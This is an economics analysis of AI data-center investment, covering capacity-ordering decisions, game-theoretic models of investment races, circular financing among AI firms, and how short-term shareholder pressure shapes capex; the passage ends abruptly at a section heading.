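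It is hard to tell whether a real company would lose more or less than $20 billion for each gigawatt it lacks. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a gigawatt costing $10 billion brings in about $21 billion, so going without it loses $11 billion after subtracting the saved bill. Under the rule, the company would then order 4 gigawatts. But much of that computing is used for research. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. By that measure, taking a gigawatt away from customers would lose almost $60 billion, and the company would order 8. A company short of chips would probably cut research before it turned customers away, so its real loss would be the value of that research, which managers can only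 guess.

Renting at short notice can limit the cost of having too little capacity. If a missing gigawatt is available for double the usual price, being short costs an extra 10, and the company should order 4. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices it called significantly higher than in its long contracts. Its spending on computing rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to the short-term purchases. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic also blamed $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic could bear the shortage partly because someone else had spare chips.

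Ordering in stages also reduces the money wasted on unused capacity. For some of its capacity, Anthropic secures the data center early and puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Buildings, power equipment and cooling make up about a third of the cost of a working rack, according to figures from Carpinelli and colleagues. If the chip order can wait, an unused gigawatt wastes about 3.3 instead of 10. Even if a missing gigawatt costs only 15, the rule now gives 0.82, so the company should secure buildings for 8 gigawatts and fill as many as it needs. The plan depends on getting chips quickly later, which is doubtful while memory makers are sold out.

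### When a wrong guess is fatal

The rule minimizes average cost, which suits a company that can survive every outcome, but Amodei's argument in the February interview is about a company that some outcomes would put out of business.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the computing capacity for that revenue a year or two ahead, and five years of that capacity would cost $5 trillion. Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion a year, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue would reach only $250 billion a year if it grew fivefold annually, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei therefore chose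 to buy less capacity and accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He called the choice a "hellish demand prediction problem".

In the earlier example, if a missing gigawatt costs 40, the rule gives an order of 8 gigawatts. Now suppose the developer runs out of money once idle capacity has cost it more than 20. With 8 gigawatts, the idle cost is 60 if demand turns out to be 2 and 40 if it turns out to be 4, so the developer fails in two cases out of three. With 4 gigawatts it always survives, because its idle cost never exceeds 20 and a missing gigawatt is lost profit, not a bill it has to pay. Ordering 4 is best as long as failure would cost the owners more than a further 40.

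A company with large profits from other businesses can still order 8. Microsoft made a profit of $36.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). At that rate, a $60 billion loss would use up less than half its annual profit. Two companies with the same forecast and costs can therefore sensibly order very different amounts, with the one that can afford the loss ordering twice as much. This helps explain why a few rich companies do most of the building, and it would still apply however often they reported their results.

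The protection has limits. Some of Microsoft's profit comes from AI customers and would shrink in the same slump. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Microsoft told investors in October that it could keep investing without borrowing or selling shares, but Alphabet has already done both. Long contracts don't remove the risk for cloud companies. If a developer goes bankrupt, the cloud company may never receive the minimum payments and is left with the idle chips.

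Amodei expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a year or two. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, argued that anyone who believed this should be buying far more computing, especially if a competitor was doing so. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of computing improves a model less than the last, that the industry couldn't produce that much anyway, and that being wrong by a year would still destroy the company. The last two points are hard to dispute, but the first is weaker if customers choose whichever model is best, because a small lead could then be worth a lot.

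Events in 2026 favored Patel's side. By the middle of the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $68 billion a year, compared with the roughly $42 billion that a steady tenfold yearly rise would have produced, and the company had to pay extra for computing it hadn't ordered. But one good year doesn't rule out the danger, and growth was slowing: revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after $6.8 billion in the second. Anthropic has since committed to far more. EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year on average. Its revenue would have to grow by more than half to match that.

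### Late deliveries

Ordering early doesn't guarantee that capacity arrives on time. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late. *Tech companies need more data centers* (ABC17 News, 2026) claims that nearly half of all planned American projects face delay or cancellation, and that industrial equipment has replaced chips as the main bottleneck. Both figures deserve caution, because the first is an upper limit and the second comes from an article written by a vendor. SK Hynix's full order book also suggests that chips are still a bottleneck. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes how developers are adapting by being more flexible and using technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

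Shortages can push spending up or down. In October 2025, Microsoft admitted that it was behind on capacity and said it had to spend more. Its capex that quarter was $34.9 billion, compared with the $30 billion it had predicted, and it planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% within its financial year, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

A year later, late deliveries had the opposite effect. *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that Microsoft had expected other companies to provide extra computing capacity in 2026, but some of the GPU contracts slipped into the first half of 2027. That delay accounts for the $5 billion cut in Microsoft's 2026 capex guidance, to $170 billion. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, so when a provider delivers leased capacity late, Microsoft records some of the spending later too.

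Microsoft hasn't publicly identified the late suppliers. IREN, a neocloud that supplies Microsoft, delayed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The timing is consistent with IREN being one of the late suppliers, but it doesn't show that it was.

Microsoft's capex guidance was $190 billion until July 2026, when it fell to $175 billion because the company changed an accounting assumption about how long its buildings last, 华尔街见闻 reports. Late delivery accounted for the other $5 billion of the $20 billion total reduction. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and to increase capex faster in the first half of 2027, partly because the delayed capacity would arrive then. Its quarterly capex would therefore suggest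 that it had slowed its plans and then sped them up, when much of the change came from suppliers' delivery dates.

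## Models of investment races between firms

A company should order more computing capacity if running short would permanently lose it customers. Its rivals are making the same calculation, so each company's best order depends on what it expects the others to build. In economists' models of such races, firms can overspend even when they calculate correctly and look many years ahead.

### The prisoner's dilemma

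Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that any large AI firm does best by investing heavily, whatever its rivals do. If they all do so, they can all end up worse off than if they had all held back, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two firms compete for AI business worth $1,000 billion before building costs. Each can spend either $100 billion or $300 billion on building, and they divide the business in proportion to their spending.

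| Profit, $ billion (A, B) | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds small** | 400, 400 | 150, 450 |
| **A builds large** | 450, 150 | 200, 200 |

Each of the two firms earns $50 billion more by building large, whatever the other does. So both build large and earn $200 billion each, half of what they would have earned if both had built small.

The result depends on the assumed numbers. If a large program cost $500 billion, building small would be more profitable whatever the other firm did, so there would be no race. If two large programs attracted enough new customers to raise the total to $1,500 billion, each firm would earn $450 billion and be better off for having built. Calling the AI build-out a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that extra capacity mostly moves customers between firms, and capex figures can't show whether it does.

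The firms must also be unable to cooperate. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they build, but they may hold back without an agreement if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm builds small until the other builds large, and from then on always builds large. The first firm to build large gains $50 billion once and loses $200 billion in every later year, so only a very impatient firm would do it. Quarterly reports would help the firms maintain this restraint, because each could see the other's capex within weeks of the quarter's end.

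Such restraint is harder in AI. A firm may need a year or two to respond to a rival's expansion, and if the winner keeps the market for good, there are no later rounds in which to punish the rival.

The table also leaves out customers, who may get lower prices and better models when both firms build large. An outcome that is bad for the two firms could therefore be good for everyone else.

### The standard contest

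Real firms choose how much to spend, and there are more than two of them. In the standard contest model, *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. (The share can also be read as its chance of winning the whole prize.)

If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its profit is V*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Another dollar of spending raises its winnings by V*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² dollars, and the firm stops when that has fallen to one dollar. Because the firms are equal, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives

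spending per firm = V(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = V(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With a prize of $1,000 billion, the formulas give these results:

| Number of firms | Each spends, $ billion | Total spending, $ billion | Profit per firm, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

The five firms in this example spend $800 billion, about as much as the five hyperscalers are on course to spend in 2026. The match is a coincidence, and the prize is an invented round number.

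In this model, each firm spends less as the number of firms rises, but total spending increases. Concentration therefore limits overspending in the model, and a race among ten hyperscalers would waste more than one among five.

The total also depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. If a firm that spends twice as much as a rival wins only about 1.4 times as much business, five firms spend $400 billion instead of $800 billion. If the highest spender takes everything and the losers still have to pay, competition can use up the whole prize. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race for AI that matches people across most intellectual work as a contest in which losers also pay.

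A fixed prize is the model's least realistic assumption, because it means that spending only moves money between firms. Suppose instead that industry revenue grows with capacity, but more slowly, so that four times the capacity brings in twice the revenue. Five firms share that revenue in proportion to their capacity. If $100 billion of total spending would maximize their joint profit, they spend $324 billion in total, because each firm counts business taken from the others as a gain. Their joint profit is then $36 billion, compared with the maximum of $100 billion.

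If demand responded more strongly to lower prices, so that quadrupling capacity roughly tripled revenue, the firms would build about 2.5 times the jointly best amount instead of 3.2 times. Over-investment is worse when demand responds less to price, because more of each firm's new business then comes from its rivals. These ratios compare investment with the amount that is best for the firms together. The best amount for society would be larger than that, because customers benefit from the lower prices.

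### The value of waiting, and how rivals destroy it

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), explained why a firm should often delay an investment it expects to be profitable. When a firm can't undo an investment, investing now means giving up the chance to learn more first.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. In a year the company will learn whether the data center is worth $16 billion or $6 billion, and the two are equally likely. Building today brings an expected gain of $1 billion. A company that waits builds only if the news is good, so it has an even chance of gaining $6 billion, worth about $2.7 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is better, even though building today would be profitable on average. (The example ignores revenue from the first year.)

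A rival may take the opportunity while the company waits. If the chance of this exceeds 63%, waiting is worth less than $1 billion and the company should build immediately.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose a firm with no competitors would build in 2030, and the first of two firms to build earns more than the second. A rival would then build in 2029 to be first, the other firm would respond by building in 2028, and the dates would keep moving earlier until the first firm earns no more than the second. By then, the benefit of waiting is gone. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that both firms may wait if being first brings only a small advantage, and that the equality between first and second does not generally hold for more than two firms.

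Steven Grenadier applied the idea to property development in *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996). In his model, developers who fear that a rival will build first can set off a burst of construction even while demand is falling. Each developer is making a sensible choice, though the result would look like irrational overbuilding to an outsider.

AI companies have good reasons to wait, since demand is uncertain and next year's chips will be better. Anthropic keeps some of the benefit of waiting by securing buildings early and choosing chips later. But with SK Hynix's memory sold out until 2029, a company that waits can lose customers and its place in suppliers' queues. *Progress and peril* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, warns that temporary shortages may increase over-investment, because firms sign long contracts to lock in capacity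 and are then more exposed if demand falls short.

Other researchers use similar models for a race to AI as capable as people. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses preemption to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when the theory of waiting would predict delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is larger than a critical size, the firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

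### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, combines the contest, early commitment and debt in one model of the AI boom. Its firms compete in a "winner-take-most" market, where a few dominant positions bring most of the revenue. Each firm ignores the harm its investment does to its rivals, so together they commit more capital than the technology's benefits to society justify. The model's numbers are based on company accounts and disclosed deals.

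In what the paper calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, so about a third of their spending is excess. Where demand is less elastic, the ratio rises to about three, and the excess to about two-thirds of spending. If those shares applied to the roughly $800 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026, the excess would be about $270 billion or $530 billion. The estimate depends heavily on how much more computing customers will buy as prices fall, which is very hard to know in advance.

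Calibration means choosing a model's numbers to match company accounts. A calibrated model can be used to estimate how much firms would over-invest if they were racing, but not to establish that they are racing. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, a BIS economist who worked on the paper, likewise raises doubts about the boom "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions", as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026). Rungcharoenkitkul also accepts that the potential demand for AI is vast and could justify a large expansion.

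Winner-take-most is a strong assumption for the cloud business, where OpenAI rents from five suppliers at once. It is more plausible for the developers of leading models if most customers choose whichever model is best, but several developers are growing at the same time. The hyperscalers may still believe that only a few firms will survive, and that belief is enough to start a race even if it is wrong.

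In the model, debt makes a bust worse by forcing fire sales. Suppose AI revenue disappoints and a firm has to sell chips to repay $30 billion. The natural buyers are other AI firms, which have had the same bad news. If chips sell for only half their normal price, the firm has to sell twice as many, which lowers the price for the next firm that needs cash. A firm without debt could keep its chips running and wait for demand to recover.

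Firms rush to build before they know how productive AI will be because a head start improves their chances in the race. This early commitment makes a bust more likely, since only a strong productivity gain can then sustain the boom, and larger booms end in deeper busts. The BIS's annual report adds that competition drives up capex, which shrinks the AI sector's surplus (its total payoff minus the cost of investment) and could turn it negative in bad scenarios.

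Debt has also become more important in the real build-out. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), another BIS publication, forecast that firms would shift from operating cash flow to debt but assessed the risks to financial stability as moderate. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that a rising share of capex relied on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

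In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data center and repays the debt from the rent. Private credit funds and other investors hold the debt, sometimes with a guarantee from a hyperscaler. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has a debt-like obligation that mostly isn't recorded as debt in its accounts.

### Circular deals

The BIS model also includes circular financing, in which suppliers finance their own customers. Telecommunications equipment makers similarly lent money to the companies that bought their equipment in the 1990s.

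The best-known AI example is Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, a news roundup on the forum LessWrong, reported the plan as a $100 billion investment. In October 2025, Nvidia's competitor AMD offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. OpenAI could buy up to 160 million of them for one cent each as it installed AMD's chips and met other conditions.

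Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also fund the AI labs that rent computing from them. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Even if Anthropic spent the full $15 billion on that computing, it would need to get the other half of the money elsewhere.

In a simplified case, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, and owns a $10 billion stake in the laboratory. It is only $3 billion out of pocket, because in effect it has paid for the stake with chips. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker must write off the stake, which wipes out the earlier profit. The reported sale doesn't show whether the laboratory's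 own customers will pay enough to cover the chips.

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common circular deals were among the world's largest AI firms between 2021 and 2025. Other AI firms supplied 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms. In 16.1% of these investments, the two firms also had a supply relationship, and these circular deals made up 46.4% of the money AI firms invested in each other. Circular deals were therefore about four and a half times as large as the others on average. The figures also imply that roughly a quarter of the money invested in AI firms came from their own suppliers or customers.

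Frost and colleagues point out that circular deals help firms secure scarce inputs and are useful when a firm's business partners know more about its prospects than outside investors do. A cloud company, for example, can see how much computing a laboratory uses. But circular deals also let laboratories with little cash spend heavily, which adds serious competitors to the race. In the standard contest model, increasing the number of firms from two to five raises total spending from $500 billion to $800 billion.

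The terms are often poorly disclosed, and the BIS warns that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders, according to Quartz (2026).

*The AI investment race* also uses network analysis to trace how one firm's trouble could spread through these links. If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, for example, Oracle would lose rent, and Microsoft would lose both a customer and much of the value of its stake. Oracle might then struggle to pay its own lenders. In this analysis, a single failure can spread this way, especially when the network is more concentrated. Having fewer firms therefore reduces waste in the standard contest but makes each failure more dangerous.

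### The same spending without a race

Wachter and Wachter use the hyperscalers' capex to estimate how much more productive AI is becoming. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar just earns back its cost, including the return investors require. If so, a surge in investment shows that firms expect a surge in productivity.

In their model, the AI sector's output is *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α. *K* is capital such as chips and buildings, *z* is productivity, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is capital's share of output. Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. The sector therefore stops investing when an extra dollar of capital brings in *r* + δ a year, where *r* is the return investors require and δ is the rate of depreciation. Leaving out the chance of future jumps in productivity, that gives

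*K* = *z* × (α/(*r* + δ))^(1/(1−α)).

If α, *r* and δ stay the same, capital grows in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter find that the investment they project through 2027 makes sense only if AI-sector productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 15% of the capital wears out each year, and the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it, the capital was then worth about $1,030 billion. Adding the spending for 2024 to 2027 and subtracting 15% a year leaves about $2,690 billion at the end of 2027, or 2.6 times as much.

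Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance in each of two years. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated from the tasks AI can do that it would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. The hyperscalers may be right to expect far more from AI than Acemoglu did, or they may be investing more than the technology justifies.

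The model can't be used to distinguish between those possibilities because it excludes the second by assumption. It treats the AI sector as a single decision-maker that maximizes its total value, so no firm ever builds to take business from another. Firms in the BIS model can calculate just as carefully, and differ only in that they count a rival's loss as their own gain.

Taken together, the two models show that spending alone isn't enough to determine both the productivity gain and the over-investment. Suppose capital has grown by a factor of 2.7. If firms hold the efficient amount, productivity has also risen by a factor of 2.7. If a race has led them to build 1.5 times the efficient amount, productivity has risen by a factor of only 1.8. If they have built three times the efficient amount, it hasn't risen at all. This comparison is rough, because it uses ratios from a different model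 and assumes that firms held the efficient amount of capital before the boom.

Later returns would be better evidence of whether firms are in a race. If Wachter and Wachter are right, AI investments should earn their required return on average, while a race would push returns lower even if demand turned out as expected. A few bad years wouldn't prove there was a race, though, because their model also allows for bad luck.

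### Storm's case that the investment cannot pay off

*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) goes further than the BIS and argues that the AI investment boom is bound to fail. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects more than $5 trillion of data center investment between 2026 and 2030 and says no realistic revenue growth could repay it.

Suppose the owners spend two-thirds of the $5 trillion on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and other assets that last twenty, roughly the split for a single rack. Once everything was in place, they would need about $1.1 trillion a year in revenue after running costs to earn a 10% return. Storm expects chips to become obsolete within two or three years. A chip that lasts three years instead of five has to earn about 50% more each year for the same return.

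Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $68 billion a year by the middle of the third quarter of 2026, about 6% of that requirement before running costs. It would have to double every year from that level to reach $1.1 trillion in 2030, and it grew much faster than that in 2026. If quarterly revenue instead kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third, it would reach about $435 billion a year by the end of 2030. OpenAI and Google also sell AI, and companies use much of the world's AI computing power to earn money from advertising, so Anthropic's revenue doesn't have to justify the whole build-out.

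The 2026 figures therefore contradict Storm's claim that $5 trillion can't pay off, though they don't show that it will. They also count against two of Storm's supporting arguments. Storm wrote that the cost of running models for customers was rising faster than revenue. At Anthropic that cost was only about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, although research used much more computing. Storm also argued that larger models had stopped improving much and that customers wouldn't pay enough for such modest services. Models have become far more capable since then, and Anthropic's customers have kept paying more for them, although many are free to leave.

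Chip sales are weaker evidence against Storm. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data center revenue reached $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Much of that revenue came from the companies whose spending Storm questions, so it reflects how much they are building and doesn't show whether their own customers will pay for it.

Storm was right about the growth of borrowing and the shortages of power equipment. But the shortages partly undermine the rest of the argument. If suppliers can't deliver enough turbines and transformers, the industry will build less than $5 trillion of data centers, and what it does build will be scarcer and easier to rent out. Shortages do the most harm when a company has already paid for chips it can't switch on.

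Losses could also differ across firms. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as speculative data centers and highly valued private developers. The largest public infrastructure companies have more revenue and profit, so even a severe bust might not ruin every firm in the race.

In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) considers what would happen if AI automated work on a very large scale. Investment would take up a growing share of the economy's output, leaving a smaller consumer market to provide the returns on further AI development. AI companies could then run short of revenue because their products work so well, whereas Storm expects a shortfall because the products disappoint.

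## Models of how short-term pressure changes investment

Firms in a race can overspend even if their managers ignore the share price. Other economists have modeled managers who care about the share price and how a project will affect the next earnings report. These managers may invest too little or too much, depending on what investors can see, and some copy other companies.

Short-term pressure from shareholders distorts investment only when managers know something that investors don't. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* (Froot, Perold and Stein, 1992) points out that a trader can profit from a factory modernization before it pays off, by selling the shares once other investors recognize its value. If investors knew everything managers know, the share price would fall whenever a manager gave up a good project, and even a shareholder planning to sell next week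 would object.

### Stein's model of hidden cuts

The economist Jeremy Stein set out the best-known model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In the model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which reflects the strength of the business, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total, so they treat a fraction of any change in profit as lasting. If that fraction is 12% and they require a return of 10% a year, an extra dollar of profit today leads them to expect 12 cents more every year, which raises the share price by $1.20.

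Managers can raise this year's profit by giving up something worth more later. They might spend less on looking after clients, or charge high prices when low ones would win loyal customers. Stein describes this as borrowing from future earnings at a bad interest rate. Investors can't see the borrowing, because the extra profit looks like the result of good business. Managers give up their weakest projects first, so each further dollar of profit now costs more in future earnings than the last.

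How far they go depends on *w*, the weight they put on today's share price. In the model, *w* is the fraction of their own shares that they are about to sell. It could also reflect pay tied to the share price, the threat of a takeover or a need to sell new stock. Managers keep borrowing until the last dollar of extra profit today costs the company this much next year:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *w*) × (1 + *wa*/*r*).

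Here *r* is the return investors require and *a* is the fraction of a profit change that they treat as lasting. If managers ignore today's price, *w* is zero and the formula gives 1 + *r*, so they reject only projects that return less than *r*. With *r* at 10%, *a* at 12% and *w* at 10%, the formula gives $1.37. Managers then reject hidden investments that return less than 37% a year, although shareholders would gain from any that return more than 10%.

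Investors expect managers to cut some investment to raise reported profit, and they subtract the expected gain when they value the company, so the cuts don't raise the share price. But if a manager stopped cutting, the company would report lower profit, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and the share price would fall. Managers therefore keep cutting, even though everyone would be better off if managers could credibly promise to stop.

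The economist Michael Jensen took the opposite view, that pressure from the stock market stops managers from wasting money. The two views are hard to test against each other because both can explain the same facts. For example, companies tend to invest less after a leveraged buyout, which loads them with debt. Jensen's supporters could say those companies cut waste, while Stein suspects they gave up some good projects too.

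Cutting investment may even give investors useful information. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models companies whose share prices have fallen for reasons that only their managers understand. If the trouble is temporary, a manager can cut investment to report a higher profit, while a company with lasting damage would find it costly to do the same. The cut wastes good projects, but it lets investors identify the healthy companies. Companies with very strong results don't need to send this signal. By that reasoning, a company as profitable as Microsoft has little to gain from cutting investment to look healthy.

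Pressure on the hyperscalers may also have been weak because they had plenty of spare cash. In Stein's model, a company with plenty of spare cash doesn't have to sell stock, so its managers can worry less about the stock price. That protection has shrunk now that Alphabet has sold stock and Meta plans to issue new shares.

Pressure is also weaker where current profit is a poor guide to the future. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A loss-making AI developer might therefore have more freedom to invest than a mature company with the same opportunities. Stein warns that a research venture inside a mature company may come under the parent's pressure for steady profits, even though the parent can supply cash.

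### How accounting changes the pressure

Suppose a project costs 10 now and returns 15 later, a gain of 5 ignoring interest. Each unit of lost current profit lowers the share price by 1.2, as before. The manager puts weight *w* on today's price and 1 − *w* on the long-run gain. Accountants may charge the whole cost against profit at once, as they generally do with research salaries, or spread it over several years, as they do with servers. In this example, they spread it over 24 quarters.

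| | Charged at once | Spread over 24 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in the first quarter | 10 | 0.42 |
| Fall in share price | 12 | 0.5 |
| The manager invests if | 5(1 − *w*) > 12*w* | 5(1 − *w*) > 0.5*w* |
| Highest *w* at which the manager invests | 0.29 | 0.91 |

A manager who gave equal weight to today's price and the long-run gain would reject the project in the first case and approve the same project in the second. Pressure to report good profits should therefore hurt research and staff training more than data centers.

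The limit of 0.91 assumes that investors look only at the first quarter's profit. If they judge the company by free cash flow, they count the whole 10 when the company pays it, and the limit falls back to 0.29. If they anticipate all 24 charges but ignore the revenue to come, the price falls by 10 and the limit is 0.33. If the revenue of 15 arrives early, spread evenly over the same 24 quarters, the company receives 0.63 and records a charge of 0.42 each quarter. Profit then rises from the start, so even a manager who cared only about today's price would invest.

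Stein describes how Analog Devices, an American semiconductor maker, invested less in young technology firms after an accounting change of this kind. By the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. It recorded the stakes at cost, so the firms' losses didn't normally reduce its own profit. From 1985, new accounting rules required it to include their expenses in its own results, and these averaged 18% of its profit over the next three years. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. A general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because the company's own research spending kept growing quickly. Still, one company is weak evidence, since it may have run out of promising firms to back.

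### Adding the reporting calendar

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) adds reporting frequency, which Stein's model leaves out. In the paper's model, investors see how much a company invests, but not which of two projects it chose or how promising the manager thought the project was. The projects cost the same, but the quick one earns more at first and the slow one earns more in total.

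| Earnings | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1 | 5 |
| **Half-year total** | **5** | **6** |

Assume still that each unit of reported profit moves the share price by 1.2. With quarterly reports, shareholders who sell after the first quarter get 3.6 more from the quick project than from the slow one, while those who sell after the second quarter get 1.2 more from the slow project. A manager who serves the current shareholders as a group therefore chooses the quick project if more than 25% of them will sell after the first quarter.

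With half-yearly reports, shareholders who sell early do so before investors have seen any results. They get the same price whichever project the company chose, so the manager chooses the slow one, however impatient the shareholders are.

Better-designed pay doesn't solve the problem in this model, because the manager is already doing what current shareholders want. These shareholders could promise future buyers that they will reward the manager only for long-run results, but once buyers believed the promise and paid more for the shares, the current shareholders would gain by breaking it.

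Gigler and colleagues also found that frequent reports can deter bad investments. They assume that the average project loses money, so if companies never reported results, investors would mark down the shares of any company that invested, and no company would invest. Half-yearly reports make investment possible, but some managers go ahead with projects they privately expect to lose money, because investors can't yet tell these projects from better ones. If shareholders are patient enough for companies to choose slow projects anyway, quarterly reports are better because they deter more of the bad investments. If shareholders are impatient, the loss of slow projects can be larger or smaller than this benefit.

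The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports could therefore encourage slow, valuable AI projects, but it could also allow more wasteful ones. Both effects depend on timing. In the example, the slow project overtakes the quick one within six months. If a data center took three years to catch up, a half-yearly report would also come too early to show it.

Researchers disagree about whether these models apply to buildings and equipment. Stein thought managers were least likely to cut this spending, because investors can see it in the accounts. Kraft and colleagues argue that managers may cut it anyway, because a new plant may take more than a quarter or two to raise sales, and investors who see poor early results may conclude that the manager chose badly.

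### When investors can see the spending

Concern for today's share price can also make a company invest too much. In *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment*, Bebchuk and Stole (1993) showed that such a company invests too little if investors can't see how much it is investing for the long run, as in Stein's model, and too much if they can see the amount but not how productive the investment is.

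A simple example illustrates the second case. Company A has strong AI opportunities and would do best to invest 40, while Company B has weak ones and would do best to invest 20. For either company, the long-run cost of investing too much is the square of the excess divided by 40, so an excess of 20 costs 10 and an excess of 40 costs 40. Investors see how much each company invests and will pay 40 more for the shares of a company they believe has strong opportunities. Managers give equal weight to today's share price and long-run value.

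If A invested 40, B would copy it, gaining 40 on its share price for a long-run loss of 10. Copying stops being worthwhile for B once A invests 60. A therefore invests 60, which is 20 more than its best amount, and accepts a loss of 10 so that investors don't mistake it for B. B goes back to investing 20.

In this example, the company with the best opportunities is the one that overspends, because managers care about the share price. If they gave today's price a weight of only 0.2, B would stop copying at 40, and A could invest its best amount.

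Data centers seem to fit this case better than Stein's. Investors can compare the hyperscalers' capex within days of each quarter's results. They have a much harder time judging what the spending will earn, because they can't see how busy the chips are, what large customers pay or how much computing goes to research that may never produce revenue.

Investment also depends on whether investors currently favor faster growth or higher profit margins, and this preference can shift. A company often has to choose between the two, and Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how that choice interacts with the way the stock market evaluates firms. While cloud companies are short of capacity, they need more data centers to grow faster, so a manager trying to please investors who reward growth would build more.

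The model may not fit hyperscalers, though. Large spending can reveal good prospects only if managers know more about them than investors do. Hyperscalers' managers know their own customers and costs, but they may be no better than outsiders at predicting AI demand several years ahead. They can also give investors more direct evidence of demand than spending. Investors can learn more from Microsoft's contracted revenue than from its capex, and publishing that figure costs the company almost nothing.

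Spending is also a poor signal if weak companies can afford to copy it. Cheap debt and circular financing make copying easier, at least for a while. Spiegel and Wilkie (1996) examined a similar question for regulated firms that build infrastructure. They found that for investment to be a credible sign of high future demand, demand may need to be highly variable, sunk costs low and managers not too focused on the short term. AI demand is variable, and a company can recover some of its costs by renting its chips to rivals. The condition on managers limits how well the theory can explain the AI boom, because managers who care too much about today's share price may all spend heavily, and investors then learn nothing from the spending totals.

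Finally, leases and part-owned sites such as Meta's make some of the spending hard to see. A manager who wanted to impress investors with the size of the build-out would presumably prefer to report the whole cost as capex.

### Copying other managers

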